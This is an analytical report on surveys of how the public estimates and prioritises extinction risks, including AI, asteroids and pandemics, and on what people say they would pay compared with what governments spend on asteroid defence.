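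The agreement on 5% is less reassuring because these surveys all asked for a percentage. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger says his team got a far lower estimate when it changed the format. Several hundred members of the public first gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed them a list of rare events with their true probabilities, such as death by lightning at about 1 in 300,000, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

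The lower number isn't necessarily closer to what people believe. When Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up, several participants chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant "very unlikely" and used whatever number seemed to express that. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

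A list of answer options can have a similar effect. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in America, Britain, Canada and Australia in 2013, and their lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "no chance, almost no chance". In that survey, 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% of those who typed their own number in 2018. Results can differ even when the format is the same. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 Americans each an identically worded question and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%.

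Other pollsters don't ask for probabilities. YouGov's *Extinction* (2022) asked 1,000 American adults how many years it will take for humans to die out. Only 7% said less than 100 years, 21% said more than 1,000, 21% said never and 31% weren't sure. These answers are compatible with a 5% risk this century, although they seem to suggest much less concern. At a constant 5% per century, extinction becomes more likely than not after about 1,350 years, so a person who believes in that risk could reasonably choose "more than 1,000 years".

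Verbal scales can make people sound more alarmed. In an American poll that YouGov published in 2023, 30% of adults under 30 and 13% of those aged 65 and over thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. There is no reliable way to convert "somewhat likely" into a percentage. In a review of polls about AI, the research group AI Impacts calls the results on extinction risk "striking but misleading" because they depend so heavily on how the question is framed.

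For Study 1a, this means that the order of the two numbers is more trustworthy than the numbers themselves. People gave both their estimate and their threshold on a scale from 0 to 100%, so the 71% whose threshold was higher probably do think extinction isn't likely enough to be the top priority. The size of the gap is much less certain. An estimate of 1 in 15 million is 4.5 million times lower than a 30% threshold, but seeing a list of rare events might lower a person's threshold as well as their estimate.

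### Where prevention ranks

People give preventing extinction a high priority when asked about it alone. In Study 1a, 63% agreed that reducing the risks of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But 71% of the same sample said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was for prevention to be the highest priority, so at least 34% agreed with the statement while giving numbers that contradict it. They probably agreed because they think the subject is important, without comparing it with anything else.

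The same participants guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and thought it should spend 11% (both medians). World income is over $100 trillion a year, so 11% is more than $10 trillion. Probably few of them had considered what the world would have to give up. The 2018 survey has the same weakness. On a scale from 0 (no resources) to 10 (the number one priority), the median respondent thought the government was at 2.5 and should be at 6.2.

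Study 2 forced a choice by asking people to rank eight issues from most to least important.

| Issue | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Improving health care | 2.6 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.8 |
| Improving education | 3.5 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.2 |
| Improving law and order | 5.1 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction in the next 100 years | 5.3 |
| Improving transportation | 5.9 |
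| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.7 |

Participants disagreed widely about where to rank preventing extinction. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.7, the largest of the eight. It would have been only 2.3 if equal numbers of people had put it in each position from first to eighth. Many participants must therefore have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom, so sixth place describes neither group well.

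The wording may also have lowered prevention's rank. The only two items about reducing a risk came sixth and last, so some people may prefer visible improvements to a lower chance of something bad. The ranking also didn't specify how much each issue would improve or what that would cost. Support for prevention looked stronger when Schubert and colleagues asked directly whether reducing extinction risk was more important to fund than areas such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.4 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant equally important.

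People see reducing the risk as a job for governments. When participants in Study 2 were asked who could meaningfully reduce it, governments scored 5.8 out of 7, companies 4.9 and ordinary citizens 3.0.

### Can arguments change people's priorities?

If people ranked extinction low only because their threshold was too high, lowering the threshold should raise its rank. Study 3 tested this by asking some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. They then answered the same question about the whole world. The control group answered only the question about the world.

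The city question reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which is still far too high for anyone who simply counts deaths. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as destroying the city, so someone who would prioritize saving the city only if its destruction were certain should prioritize preventing extinction at a probability of 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. The 9.5% median is 760 times higher.

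Participants then rated how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five current issues, from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 among those who had considered the city, a difference that could be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't mainly form their priorities by comparing how likely they think extinction is with how likely it would need to be to take priority.

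This experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The city question reduced the share of people whose threshold exceeded their estimate from 75% to 63%, so it gave only about 12% of participants a new reason to put extinction first. If each of them had moved up one point on the seven-point scale, the average would have risen by 0.12, close to the 0.10 the researchers observed and too small for a sample of 1,000 to detect reliably. The city question may also have changed participants' answers without changing their minds, because a person who has just written 10% for a city will feel obliged to write something lower for the world.

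In Study 4, the researchers gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute course on calculating expected value, which means multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it is and adding up the results. One exercise involved a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but worth preparing for because it could kill thousands of people. Of these participants, 85% solved at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them all to use the method in the rest of the survey.

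The training reduced the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, but it barely changed the threshold (20%, against 22% in the control group) or the priority given to preventing extinction (−0.69 against −0.68). If priorities followed probability, the lower estimate should have reduced the priority too. This result is better evidence than Study 3 that people's priorities are fairly fixed, although the participants may just have failed to apply an unfamiliar method to an unfamiliar subject.

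The control groups of the two experiments also differed, which Coleman and colleagues don't discuss. On nearly the same question, two months apart, participants in Study 3 leaned towards preventing extinction (+0.54) and those in Study 4 leaned towards current issues (−0.68). That gap is about twelve times the effect of the city question. Participants in Study 3 had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have made extinction more vivid, but this is a guess. Even if arguments do little to change people's priorities, the answers they give may depend a good deal on what comes before the question in a survey.

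In a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares tried to persuade the audience that extinction from AI is likely, which neither experiment had attempted for any cause of extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for about 35 minutes with the Harvard physics educator Greg Kestin, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 attendees who completed a survey both before and after the event.

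The attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

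So arguments can raise both estimates and priority among people who come to hear them. But this audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and began with a median estimate ten times the public's 5% for all causes together. Nearly everyone already agreed about priority, and the rise from 93% to 96% amounts to two or three people. There was no comparison group, and about half of the roughly 180 attendees didn't complete both surveys. Those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous.

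The 15 volunteers who had previously heard only a little about the subject were the most like the general public. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade, but 15 volunteers can't show how a random sample of Americans would respond.

The priority question was also much easier to agree with than Coleman's ranking. It asked whether AI risk should be "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and someone can say yes while still putting health care, poverty and education first. To find out whether an argument like Soares's changes that order, researchers would have to present it to randomly chosen members of the public and then make them choose between these priorities. ORI plans to run nationally representative surveys and experiments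 by 2028 that include the opportunity costs for other global problems.

### What people think could end humanity

When a survey asks about "extinction" without naming a cause, people's priorities may depend on the cause they have in mind. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimate that 58% of Britons would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids or other cosmic events, and only 9% AI. Combining all answers about war with those about weapons gives 75%. Britons who are asked about preventing extinction in general are therefore mostly thinking of war and climate change.

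YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change, 29% pandemics and 17% AI. Most causes scored lower than in the open survey, probably because people picked fewer of them, but AI scored almost twice as high. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, or worry that mentioning it would look silly.

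The figure for AI is also changing faster than the others. In YouGov's tracking it was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is a later survey of 300 Americans, whose author calls the method rough and trusts the upward trend more than the 24% figure. Given the progress of AI since 2024, Elsey and Moss's 9% is probably out of date.

These surveys record which causes people name but don't measure how likely people think each one is. In an earlier American survey that Elsey and Moss mention, the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI alone by 2100 at 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is three times the figure from Coleman's American samples for all causes together. Karger's participants gave 2% for AI when they answered in percentages.

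### Belief in the end of the world

Many more people expect the end soon when asked about "the world" instead of the human species. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime. Its main survey had 1,409 participants, including Catholics, Mainline and Evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is living in the end times* (2022) reports a higher figure for a more explicitly religious belief.

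Neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk. Matthew Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilization, the destruction of the Earth or a transformation that leads to utopia. A Christian who expects the righteous to live on in a restored world could say both that the end is near and that humans will never die out.

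The study is more informative about who wants to act. Billet and his co-authors asked people how soon they expect the world to end, whether humans or divine forces will cause it, how much personal control they feel they have, and whether the end will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five types of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe it was, how much of it they could tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions included martial law and devoting a massive part of the national budget to the problem (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

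UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who believed the end is near and that humans are causing it saw the risks as more severe and supported more extreme action. Those who believed divine forces control the end were less willing to support preventive measures. Two people who are equally sure the end is coming can therefore disagree about whether their government should try to prevent it, and a survey that measures only perceived likelihood will not show that disagreement.

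The links remained when the researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, but the survey can't show that the beliefs cause the attitudes. Petrova notes that people who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but also gave more support to extreme action against it, which puzzled the team.

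## What would people spend on asteroid defence, and what do governments spend?

Asteroid defence has its own budget and a technology that works, so we can compare what the public says about it with what governments spend on it. In September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid, and changed its orbit.

Most of the dangerous asteroids are too small to cause extinction. One more than a kilometre wide could cause a global catastrophe or worse, but there are far more "city-killers", which are about the size of a football stadium. Polls usually ask about asteroids that could hit the Earth without giving a size, so the answers combine concern about local disasters with concern about extinction. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* therefore estimates the value of detection twice, once with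 a real chance of extinction and once without. If an impact can't cause extinction, the value of detection depends mainly on how many people would die in the impact and the decades after it.

### Popular, at no stated cost

In a 2023 survey of 10,329 Americans by the Pew Research Center, 60% said monitoring asteroids and other objects that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA. It came first among the nine tasks in Kennedy and Tyson's *Americans' Views of Space* (2023). Monitoring the Earth's climate came second with 50%, while sending astronauts to the Moon (12%) and to Mars (11%) came last. Only 2% thought NASA shouldn't monitor asteroids at all.

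Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that respondents rated each NASA task separately and could call any number of them a top priority. On average, they did so for 2.3 of the six tasks that everyone rated. The question did not mention costs or require respondents to choose a task to cut. It also concerned watching for asteroids, not deflecting them, and did not compare NASA's work with health care or schools.

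Support for asteroid monitoring seems broad and stable. Majorities of Democrats (64%) and Republicans (57%) called it a top priority, and the overall share who did so fell by only two points in the five years from 2018. Over the same period, the share fell by 13 points for climate monitoring and by 15 for seeking life on other planets.

Other polls show how much the percentages depend on the answer options. According to VOA News' *Americans to NASA*, two thirds of respondents in an Associated Press-NORC poll called monitoring asteroids and comets "very or extremely important". In Ipsos' *Americans express pride in U.S. space program* (2026), 59% said landing astronauts on Mars was important, whereas only 11% of Pew's respondents had called it a top priority. Deflection may divide people more than monitoring does. When YouGov's *Researchers are developing robotic spacecrafts to deflect an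 asteroid* (2021) asked 6,191 Americans how high a priority deflection should be for space scientists, no more than 35% chose any one answer.

An asteroid scare in early 2025 could have shown whether people want more protection when the danger seems real, but there is no known poll about it. According to *Statement of Dr. Nicola J. Fox* (2025), her testimony to Congress, NASA discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about the size of a 15-storey building, in December 2024. The chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 peaked at 3% in February 2025, according to *Existential AI risk* (2025) by the economist Judith Chevalier, and astronomers ruled it out as a threat later that month. Two months later, YouGov's *Should government funding of space exploration be increased, kept the same* (2025) found that 25% of 4,390 Americans wanted more funding for space exploration, 38% wanted the same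 and 16% wanted less. The question covered everything from telescopes to Mars landings, so the results reveal little about support for asteroid defence.

There is also no known contingent valuation survey of asteroid defence, but there is a similar survey for a particle collider proposed for CERN, the European physics laboratory. According to the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), the median American was willing to contribute 24 Swiss francs and the median Japanese respondent nothing. The argument that people would pay for asteroid defence relies on priority ratings like Pew's and on how people divide imaginary budgets.

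### A tenth of an imaginary budget

Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, came closest to asking about spending. In February 2023 they surveyed 2,971 people online, about half in the United States and half in Britain. Participants divided a hypothetical disaster-management budget among several hazards and gave an average of about 10.5% to planetary defence (protection against asteroids and comets). When they divided the budget again at the end of the survey, they gave planetary defence about 3 percentage points more, usually taking it from infectious disease.

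Whether 10.5% is a large share depends on how many hazards shared the budget. If there were nine or ten, an even split would have produced about the same figure. The rise at the end of the survey is also hard to interpret, because participants had just been thinking about asteroids and there was no comparison group that had read about something else. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the share rose because participants had learned about planetary defence, or because they thought the COVID-19 pandemic was over.

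The same people were much less enthusiastic when asked about actual funding. About 53% wanted to keep it at its present level, 35% wanted an increase and 12% wanted a cut. Only 5% wanted a large increase.

These answers are hard to reconcile with a 10.5% share unless participants didn't know how little governments spend. NASA requested $138 million for planetary defence for 2023, about 0.5% of its total request of $25.4 billion. That sum would be 10.5% of a disaster budget of only $1.3 billion, and America spends many times that on disasters. Since 72% of participants had never heard of DART, most of them probably didn't know the current level of spending, and "keep it the same" is a natural answer for someone who doesn't know.

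Reminding people that the money has other uses made little difference. Before the funding question, each participant read one of five short texts about planetary defence. Support was only 0.08 points lower on a five-point scale among those told that the money would come at the expense of other government programmes than among those who read a neutral text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the text didn't name any programme that would lose money, and people might object more to a cut in hospital funding, for example. Texts about benefits to the economy and to national security raised support by 0.08 and 0.05 points, but these effects were statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' other characteristics and opinions.

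### Does a likelier impact make people want to spend more?

Melamed and colleagues asked participants how likely an asteroid disaster was in their lifetime, with options ranging from less than 1% to more than 75%. More than half chose an answer above 1%, which is far too high by the standard models of impact risk. Each step up in their answer was associated with 0.077 points more support for funding on the five-point scale. Someone who chose the highest option would therefore score less than 0.4 points higher than an otherwise similar person who chose the lowest.

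This is a correlation, so a higher estimate may not cause people to want more funding. People who already favour planetary defence may choose a higher number to justify it, or an anxious temperament may affect both answers. A general wish to give space activities priority predicted support for funding much better, at 0.31 points per step. The 2018 survey of extinction risk found a similarly weak link with estimates of the danger. Both results concern how large people think the danger is, not how much it would be reduced.

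People also want protection from asteroids even though they think an impact is unlikely. In another survey that Melamed and colleagues describe, from 2018, people judged an asteroid impact the second least likely of 100 possible risks. That same year, 62% of Pew's respondents called asteroid monitoring a top priority.

### Which missions people support

A deflection mission can be unpopular even when planetary defence is popular. Melamed and colleagues asked each participant to rate three hypothetical missions from 1 to 5. The missions varied at random in whether the country acted alone or with others, whether the spacecraft rammed the asteroid or carried a nuclear explosive, and whether it launched soon after discovery or close to the time of impact.

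On average, people rated a mission 0.65 points lower if it used a nuclear explosive instead of ramming the asteroid, 0.59 lower if it launched late instead of early, and 0.56 lower if their country acted alone instead of with others. The statistical model adds these effects together, so it gives a predicted rating for every type of mission.

| Mission | Predicted rating (3 = neutral) |
|---|---|
| With other countries, ramming, early | 3.99 |
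| The same, but alone | 3.43 |
| The same, but late | 3.41 |
| The same, but nuclear | 3.34 |
| Any two of the unpopular features | 2.76 to 2.84 |
| Alone, nuclear and late | 2.20 |

In Melamed and colleagues' figures, a mission with one unpopular feature still scores above 3, which means more support than opposition. Support turns negative only once a mission has two. They nevertheless conclude that a mission needs all three popular features to keep more support than opposition. They seem to have looked at the average for all nuclear missions, many of which were also late or unilateral.

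In preferring an early launch, participants apparently accepted the risk of wasting money to get better protection, although they were not given a price or a probability of success. An early mission is more likely to be a waste, because astronomers often discover later that an asteroid would have missed. But it is also cheaper, needs a smaller push and leaves time for a second attempt.

### What citizens told NASA

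In November 2014 NASA paid for two day-long forums, one in Phoenix and one in Boston, where 186 members of the public discussed asteroids with trained facilitators. The Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network, a group of universities, science museums and think tanks, organized the forums. It recruited participants to match each state's population and limited the number of space enthusiasts. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) describes the results.

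Unlike the polls, the forums gave participants prices for two of the options. Participants could keep the existing system for finding asteroids, extend the network of ground-based telescopes for about $50 million a year over several decades, or launch a space telescope for about $500 million. The space telescope received 88% of the votes, the ground network 8% and the existing system 4%. Most groups considered cost, but very few worried about it. One participant argued that the cheaper option would be the real waste because it was less likely to work.

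The vote is weaker evidence of willingness to pay than the prices suggest. Over 20 years the ground network would have cost $1 billion, so a single space telescope was arguably the cheaper of the two new systems as well as the better one. The telescope would also have cost only about $1.50 per American, and most groups expected other countries or private companies to share the bill. Participants had just watched a planetarium show about asteroids and could question NASA experts, whose presence may have discouraged them from arguing for doing less. Still, almost nobody chose to save money by leaving things as they were.

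In another session, participants chose how to respond to an asteroid 25 to 100 metres wide that might hit the Earth in four years. They could vote for more than one response.

| Response | 75% chance of impact | 25% chance of impact | 75% chance, asteroid of 500 to 1,000 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Civil defence | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Ramming it with a spacecraft | 67% | 62% | 42% |
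| Nuclear explosion | 57% | 41% | 86% |

When the chance of impact fell from 75% to 25%, support for a nuclear explosion dropped by 16 points, but support for ramming the asteroid and for civil defence hardly changed. This is reasonable, because a 25% chance of a regional disaster justifies a good deal of effort, but the dangers of a nuclear launch are worth accepting only when the threat is greater. Still, Tomblin and colleagues found that participants mentioned probabilities without really calculating with them. One wrote that "if there's a chance of impact, especially 20%, action should still be taken".

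A nuclear explosion was the most popular option across all the scenarios, whereas in Melamed's experiment it was the least popular feature. The size of the asteroid probably explains the difference. According to the forum materials, nuclear explosives might be the only effective defence against an asteroid more than a kilometre wide, while Melamed's mission descriptions didn't include a threat that only nuclear explosives could stop. Forum participants were still reluctant to choose the nuclear option. David Gamez, who took part in Phoenix, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* that he hesitated because of the fallout until the others at his table persuaded him.

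Participants also favoured putting an international partnership led by NASA in charge, and they distrusted private companies. Sue Hakala, who also took part in Phoenix, remembers the worry that a company would ask the world, "how much is it worth to you?" Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, says people were disappointed to learn that the agency wasn't already doing more.

### Less than a dollar a year

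NASA's budget for planetary defence has grown in about 15 years from a few million dollars a year to well over $100 million, according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. The 2025 figure comes to just under 90 cents per American.

Congress has sometimes been keener on asteroid defence than NASA. In 2005 it ordered the agency to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided little money at first. In 2022 NASA's asteroid-hunting space telescope, NEO Surveyor, needed $170 million for the following year. NASA asked for $40 million, and Congress gave it $90 million. The telescope will launch no earlier than autumn 2027, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025).

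Chevalier works out what value of life would justify these sums, to judge whether they are high or low. She was responding to the economist Charles Jones, who had used the value of a statistical life to argue for much higher spending on AI risk. She wanted to see whether governments spend that much on a comparable danger.

She starts with two annual probabilities from a US government report. An asteroid that could end civilization hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years, and one that could cause mass casualties locally hits about once in 20,000 years. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so she counts 2% of the local impacts:

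1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million per year

She then guesses that American efforts have halved this risk. Over ten years, the reduction is

½ × 2.4 in a million × 10 ≈ 1.2 in 100,000

For a population of 340 million, that means about 4,080 fewer expected deaths. At a total cost of $3 billion, which she considers generous, this comes to about $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark is $7.5 million, ten times as much. At that benchmark, the reduction would be worth $90 to each American over the ten years, but the government spent about $9 per person.

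Chevalier calls parts of this a back-of-the-envelope guess, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. She adds the two probabilities, which treats a city-killer that lands anywhere in the United States as if it killed all 340 million Americans. If it killed a million people instead, halving that risk for ten years would save only five lives, and nearly all the benefit would come from preventing the larger impacts.

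The figure for those larger impacts is also too high for the period she considers, because it is a long-run average. By 2015 astronomers had found an estimated 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none of them was likely to threaten the Earth for centuries. Most of the danger from large asteroids had therefore been ruled out before the $3 billion programme began. If 5% of it remained, the programme saved far fewer lives than Chevalier assumes, at a far higher cost per life.

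Her ten-year limit has the opposite effect. She describes the reduction as permanent as long as NASA keeps monitoring, and a catalogue of asteroid orbits is useful for much longer than a decade. The table below applies these changes one after another, with no discounting and no extra maintenance costs.

| Assumptions | Expected American lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's own | 4,080 | $0.74 million |
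| A city-killer that hits America kills a million people | 2,430 | $1.2 million |
| Earlier surveys had also removed 95% of the risk from large asteroids | 126 | $24 million |
| The benefit also lasts 50 years | 632 | $4.7 million |

The answer moves from a tenth of the benchmark to three times it, then back below it. Other guesses matter as much. If NASA's work has removed a tenth of the risk instead of half, Chevalier's original figure rises to $3.7 million. She mentions that the programme may also have had diminishing returns, so that the last dollar bought less safety than the average one. She still concludes that spending is probably low, but her calculation can't show this if only American lives are counted.

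American spending looks much lower if the benefits to people in other countries count too. An asteroid that ended civilization would threaten about 8 billion people, more than 23 times the population of the United States, and a successful deflection would protect them all. Spending by other governments doesn't make up the difference. Chevalier puts Europe's at no more than $193 million a year, about half as much per person as America's, and other countries spend very little.

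Darden School of Business' *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection* describes a decision tree with more than 200 branches that Asa Palley and his colleagues built to assess new telescopes. They found that the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which opened in 2025, is worth its cost for detecting asteroids if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million, and that adding NEO Surveyor is worthwhile above $3 million. American regulators use much higher values, so both telescopes are easily worth their cost. They also found that asteroids no more than 140 metres wide now pose a greater combined threat than those of 500 metres or more, because astronomers have found nearly all the large ones and hardly any of the small ones. Much of what governments now spend on asteroid defence therefore protects against local disasters.

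### Why spend so little?

Chevalier finds it puzzling that spending is low when the public favours asteroid defence. She writes that 60% of Pew's respondents wanted it to be NASA's highest priority, but those respondents called asteroid monitoring a top priority, and many gave other tasks the same rating. The gap between opinion and spending is therefore smaller than she suggests, because someone can want NASA to monitor asteroids and be content with spending of 90 cents a year.

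One of her explanations is that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. The asteroid polls don't test this, since they include no questions about extinction. The 30% threshold in Coleman's survey does imply that people give extinction surprisingly little weight. But if most asteroid spending now goes towards preventing local disasters, the public's view of extinction can't explain much of the budget.

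She also suggests that people may care a lot but fail to press for more spending because they can't judge very small probabilities. Melamed's participants did judge such probabilities badly, but most overestimated the danger, which should have made them demand more protection. A better explanation is that people don't know what governments spend. People who have never heard of DART can't tell whether the government is doing too little, and there is no sign that voters have punished anyone for doing too little.

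Finally, each country has a reason to let others pay. This fits the international pattern well, since the United States pays the most and many countries pay almost nothing. Ordinary people seem less inclined than governments to let others pay. Melamed's participants expected some countries to leave the work to others, but still preferred joint missions and, on average, felt some obligation to protect even rival nations.

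The programme's managers may also have been satisfied with what they had. Johnson said in 2021 that planetary defence had reached "about the right level of resource and attention", and that the challenge would be to keep it there.

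## What would people pay to prevent other catastrophes, and what does the official value of a life imply?

No known survey measures what people would pay for asteroid defence, but a few cover pandemics and space debris. Typical offers range from a one-time payment of about €16 to a few hundred euros a year. Economists' estimates based on the value of a statistical life can reach thousands of dollars per person per year for lowering a catastrophic risk.

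### A pandemic warning system

*Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases* (Himmler, van Exel and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 3,140 people aged 18 to 65 in Britain, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands in early 2018, two years before Covid. Respondents considered an international system to detect and contain outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola, SARS and bird flu, which every adult in the participating countries would fund through a monthly tax. They marked the amounts they would definitely pay and would definitely not pay, then named an exact maximum in between.

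Respondents offered an average of €21.80 a month per household, with a median of €10. National averages ranged from €8.89 in Hungary to €28.33 in Denmark. These figures exclude the roughly 10% of respondents who offered nothing as a protest, mostly because they thought paying was the government's job. They also exclude everyone who offered more than 5% of their household income, which the researchers considered unrealistic.

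The main question left out how much the system would lower anyone's risk, because the researchers wanted to value the feeling of safety rather than a particular health gain, and because nobody knew how well such a system would work. The €21.80 therefore reflects whatever benefit each person imagined. About half of those with home contents insurance thought the system was worth roughly as much as their policy.

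Other questions in the same survey did state a risk. *Did the COVID-19 pandemic change the willingness to pay* (Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer, 2021) reports the answers, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Stated benefit of the system | Average monthly payment, 2018 |
|---|---|
| None stated | €20 |
| The risk of catching a virus that causes a year of poor health falls from 4% to 2% | €21 |
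| The same risk falls from 4% to 0% | €23 |
| The risk of catching a virus that kills immediately falls from 4% to 2% | €22 |

People offered almost the same amount to halve a 4% risk of death as to halve a 4% risk of a bad year. A household that paid €22 a month for a year would spend €264 on a two-percentage-point cut in the risk of death, which implies a value of a statistical life of €13,200. Official values are hundreds of times higher. Everyone first answered the question that stated no benefit, so many people may have stayed close to the amount they gave there.

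The researchers repeated the survey with 3,979 people in March and April 2020, when Covid was spreading across Europe. The average payment for the system with no stated benefit rose from €20 to €28, and the median from €9 to €13. Payments nearly doubled in Denmark and hardly changed in Hungary, which had few cases at the time. But among the 650 people who took both surveys, payments stayed level or fell. Either most people already had something like Covid in mind in 2018, or the amounts don't depend much on how large the danger seems.

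People would also pay to protect only themselves. Catma and Varol (2021), in *Willingness to Pay for a Hypothetical COVID-19 Vaccine in the United States*, surveyed 1,285 Americans in November 2020. On average, respondents would pay about $319 for a vaccine that was 95% effective for three years. In the experiment *Acceptance of Vaccinations in Pandemic Outbreaks*, people would pay €6 for a vaccine that was 10% more effective if the outbreak was mild, €20 if it was moderate and €39 if it was severe. So severity can matter a good deal when people compare outbreaks directly, even though people would pay almost no more for the warning system when the virus was deadly.

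### Satellites, warming and nuclear war

Space debris directly threatens satellites rather than lives. Each collision creates fragments that can cause further collisions, and this chain reaction could make some orbits unusable. In August 2023 a team led from Seoul National University asked 1,028 Koreans about protecting their country's Earth observation satellites, which help with disaster response and national defence. The results appear in the OECD's *The Economics of Space Sustainability* (2024).

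Respondents watched three short videos and took a quiz to check that they had understood them. They were told that debris would disable all of Korea's new satellites within ten years, but that every satellite would keep working if the government paid for radar, thrusters and shields. Both outcomes were presented as certain. Each person said yes or no to a one-time tax of 1,000 to 30,000 won (€0.70 to €22).

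The estimated average was 21,171 won per household, or about €16, which comes to €370 million for the whole country. That average includes the 18% who refused to pay in protest, often because they thought existing taxes should cover the cost. Leaving them out raises it to 32,755 won, which is more than the survey asked anyone to pay. The study values only the loss of Korea's own satellites, not the much larger loss if whole orbits became unusable for every country.

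There is no known contingent valuation survey about lowering the probability of nuclear war, or of warming severe enough to cause a global catastrophe, even though war and climate change are the causes of extinction that Britons name most often. Surveys about ordinary climate policy are not a substitute, because someone who would pay for lower emissions may be thinking of heatwaves and floods. Researchers would also struggle to describe a project with a known effect on the risk of nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley list measures such as new treaties and taking missiles off high alert, but concede that experts disagree about what these would achieve.

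### One disaster or many accidents

Many people assume that the public dreads one disaster that kills 1,000 people more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Someone with this aversion to catastrophe would rather accept ten certain deaths in separate accidents than a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000, even though both would kill ten people on average. If most people felt this way, a value of life based on accidents at work would be too low for catastrophes.

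*Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) suggests that dread and a lack of control might double the value of preventing a death from terrorism.

Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between preventing deaths from different causes. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*, people valued preventing a death from terrorism about as much as preventing one from a traffic accident, and almost twice as much as preventing one from a natural disaster. These results don't fit a general preference for avoiding large disasters, which would have put both terrorism and natural disasters above traffic accidents.

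The causes differ in more than how many people die at once, so the results can't isolate the effect of that number. Traffic poses a greater personal risk to most Americans, so respondents may have favoured the policy that protected them. Terrorists also kill on purpose, and some respondents may have thought that people who live on a flood plain accept the danger. A better experiment would keep the cause and the expected number of deaths the same and vary only how many people die together.

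People's answers about extinction don't show an aversion to catastrophe either. In the city experiment by Coleman and colleagues, the median threshold for extinction was hundreds of times higher than a simple count of deaths would justify, whereas an aversion to catastrophe should have made it lower than the count would justify. People seem to give each death less weight as the total grows, although some participants may just have found it hard to work with very small probabilities. The public's supposed aversion to catastrophe is therefore little reason to raise the official value of a life for extinction risks.

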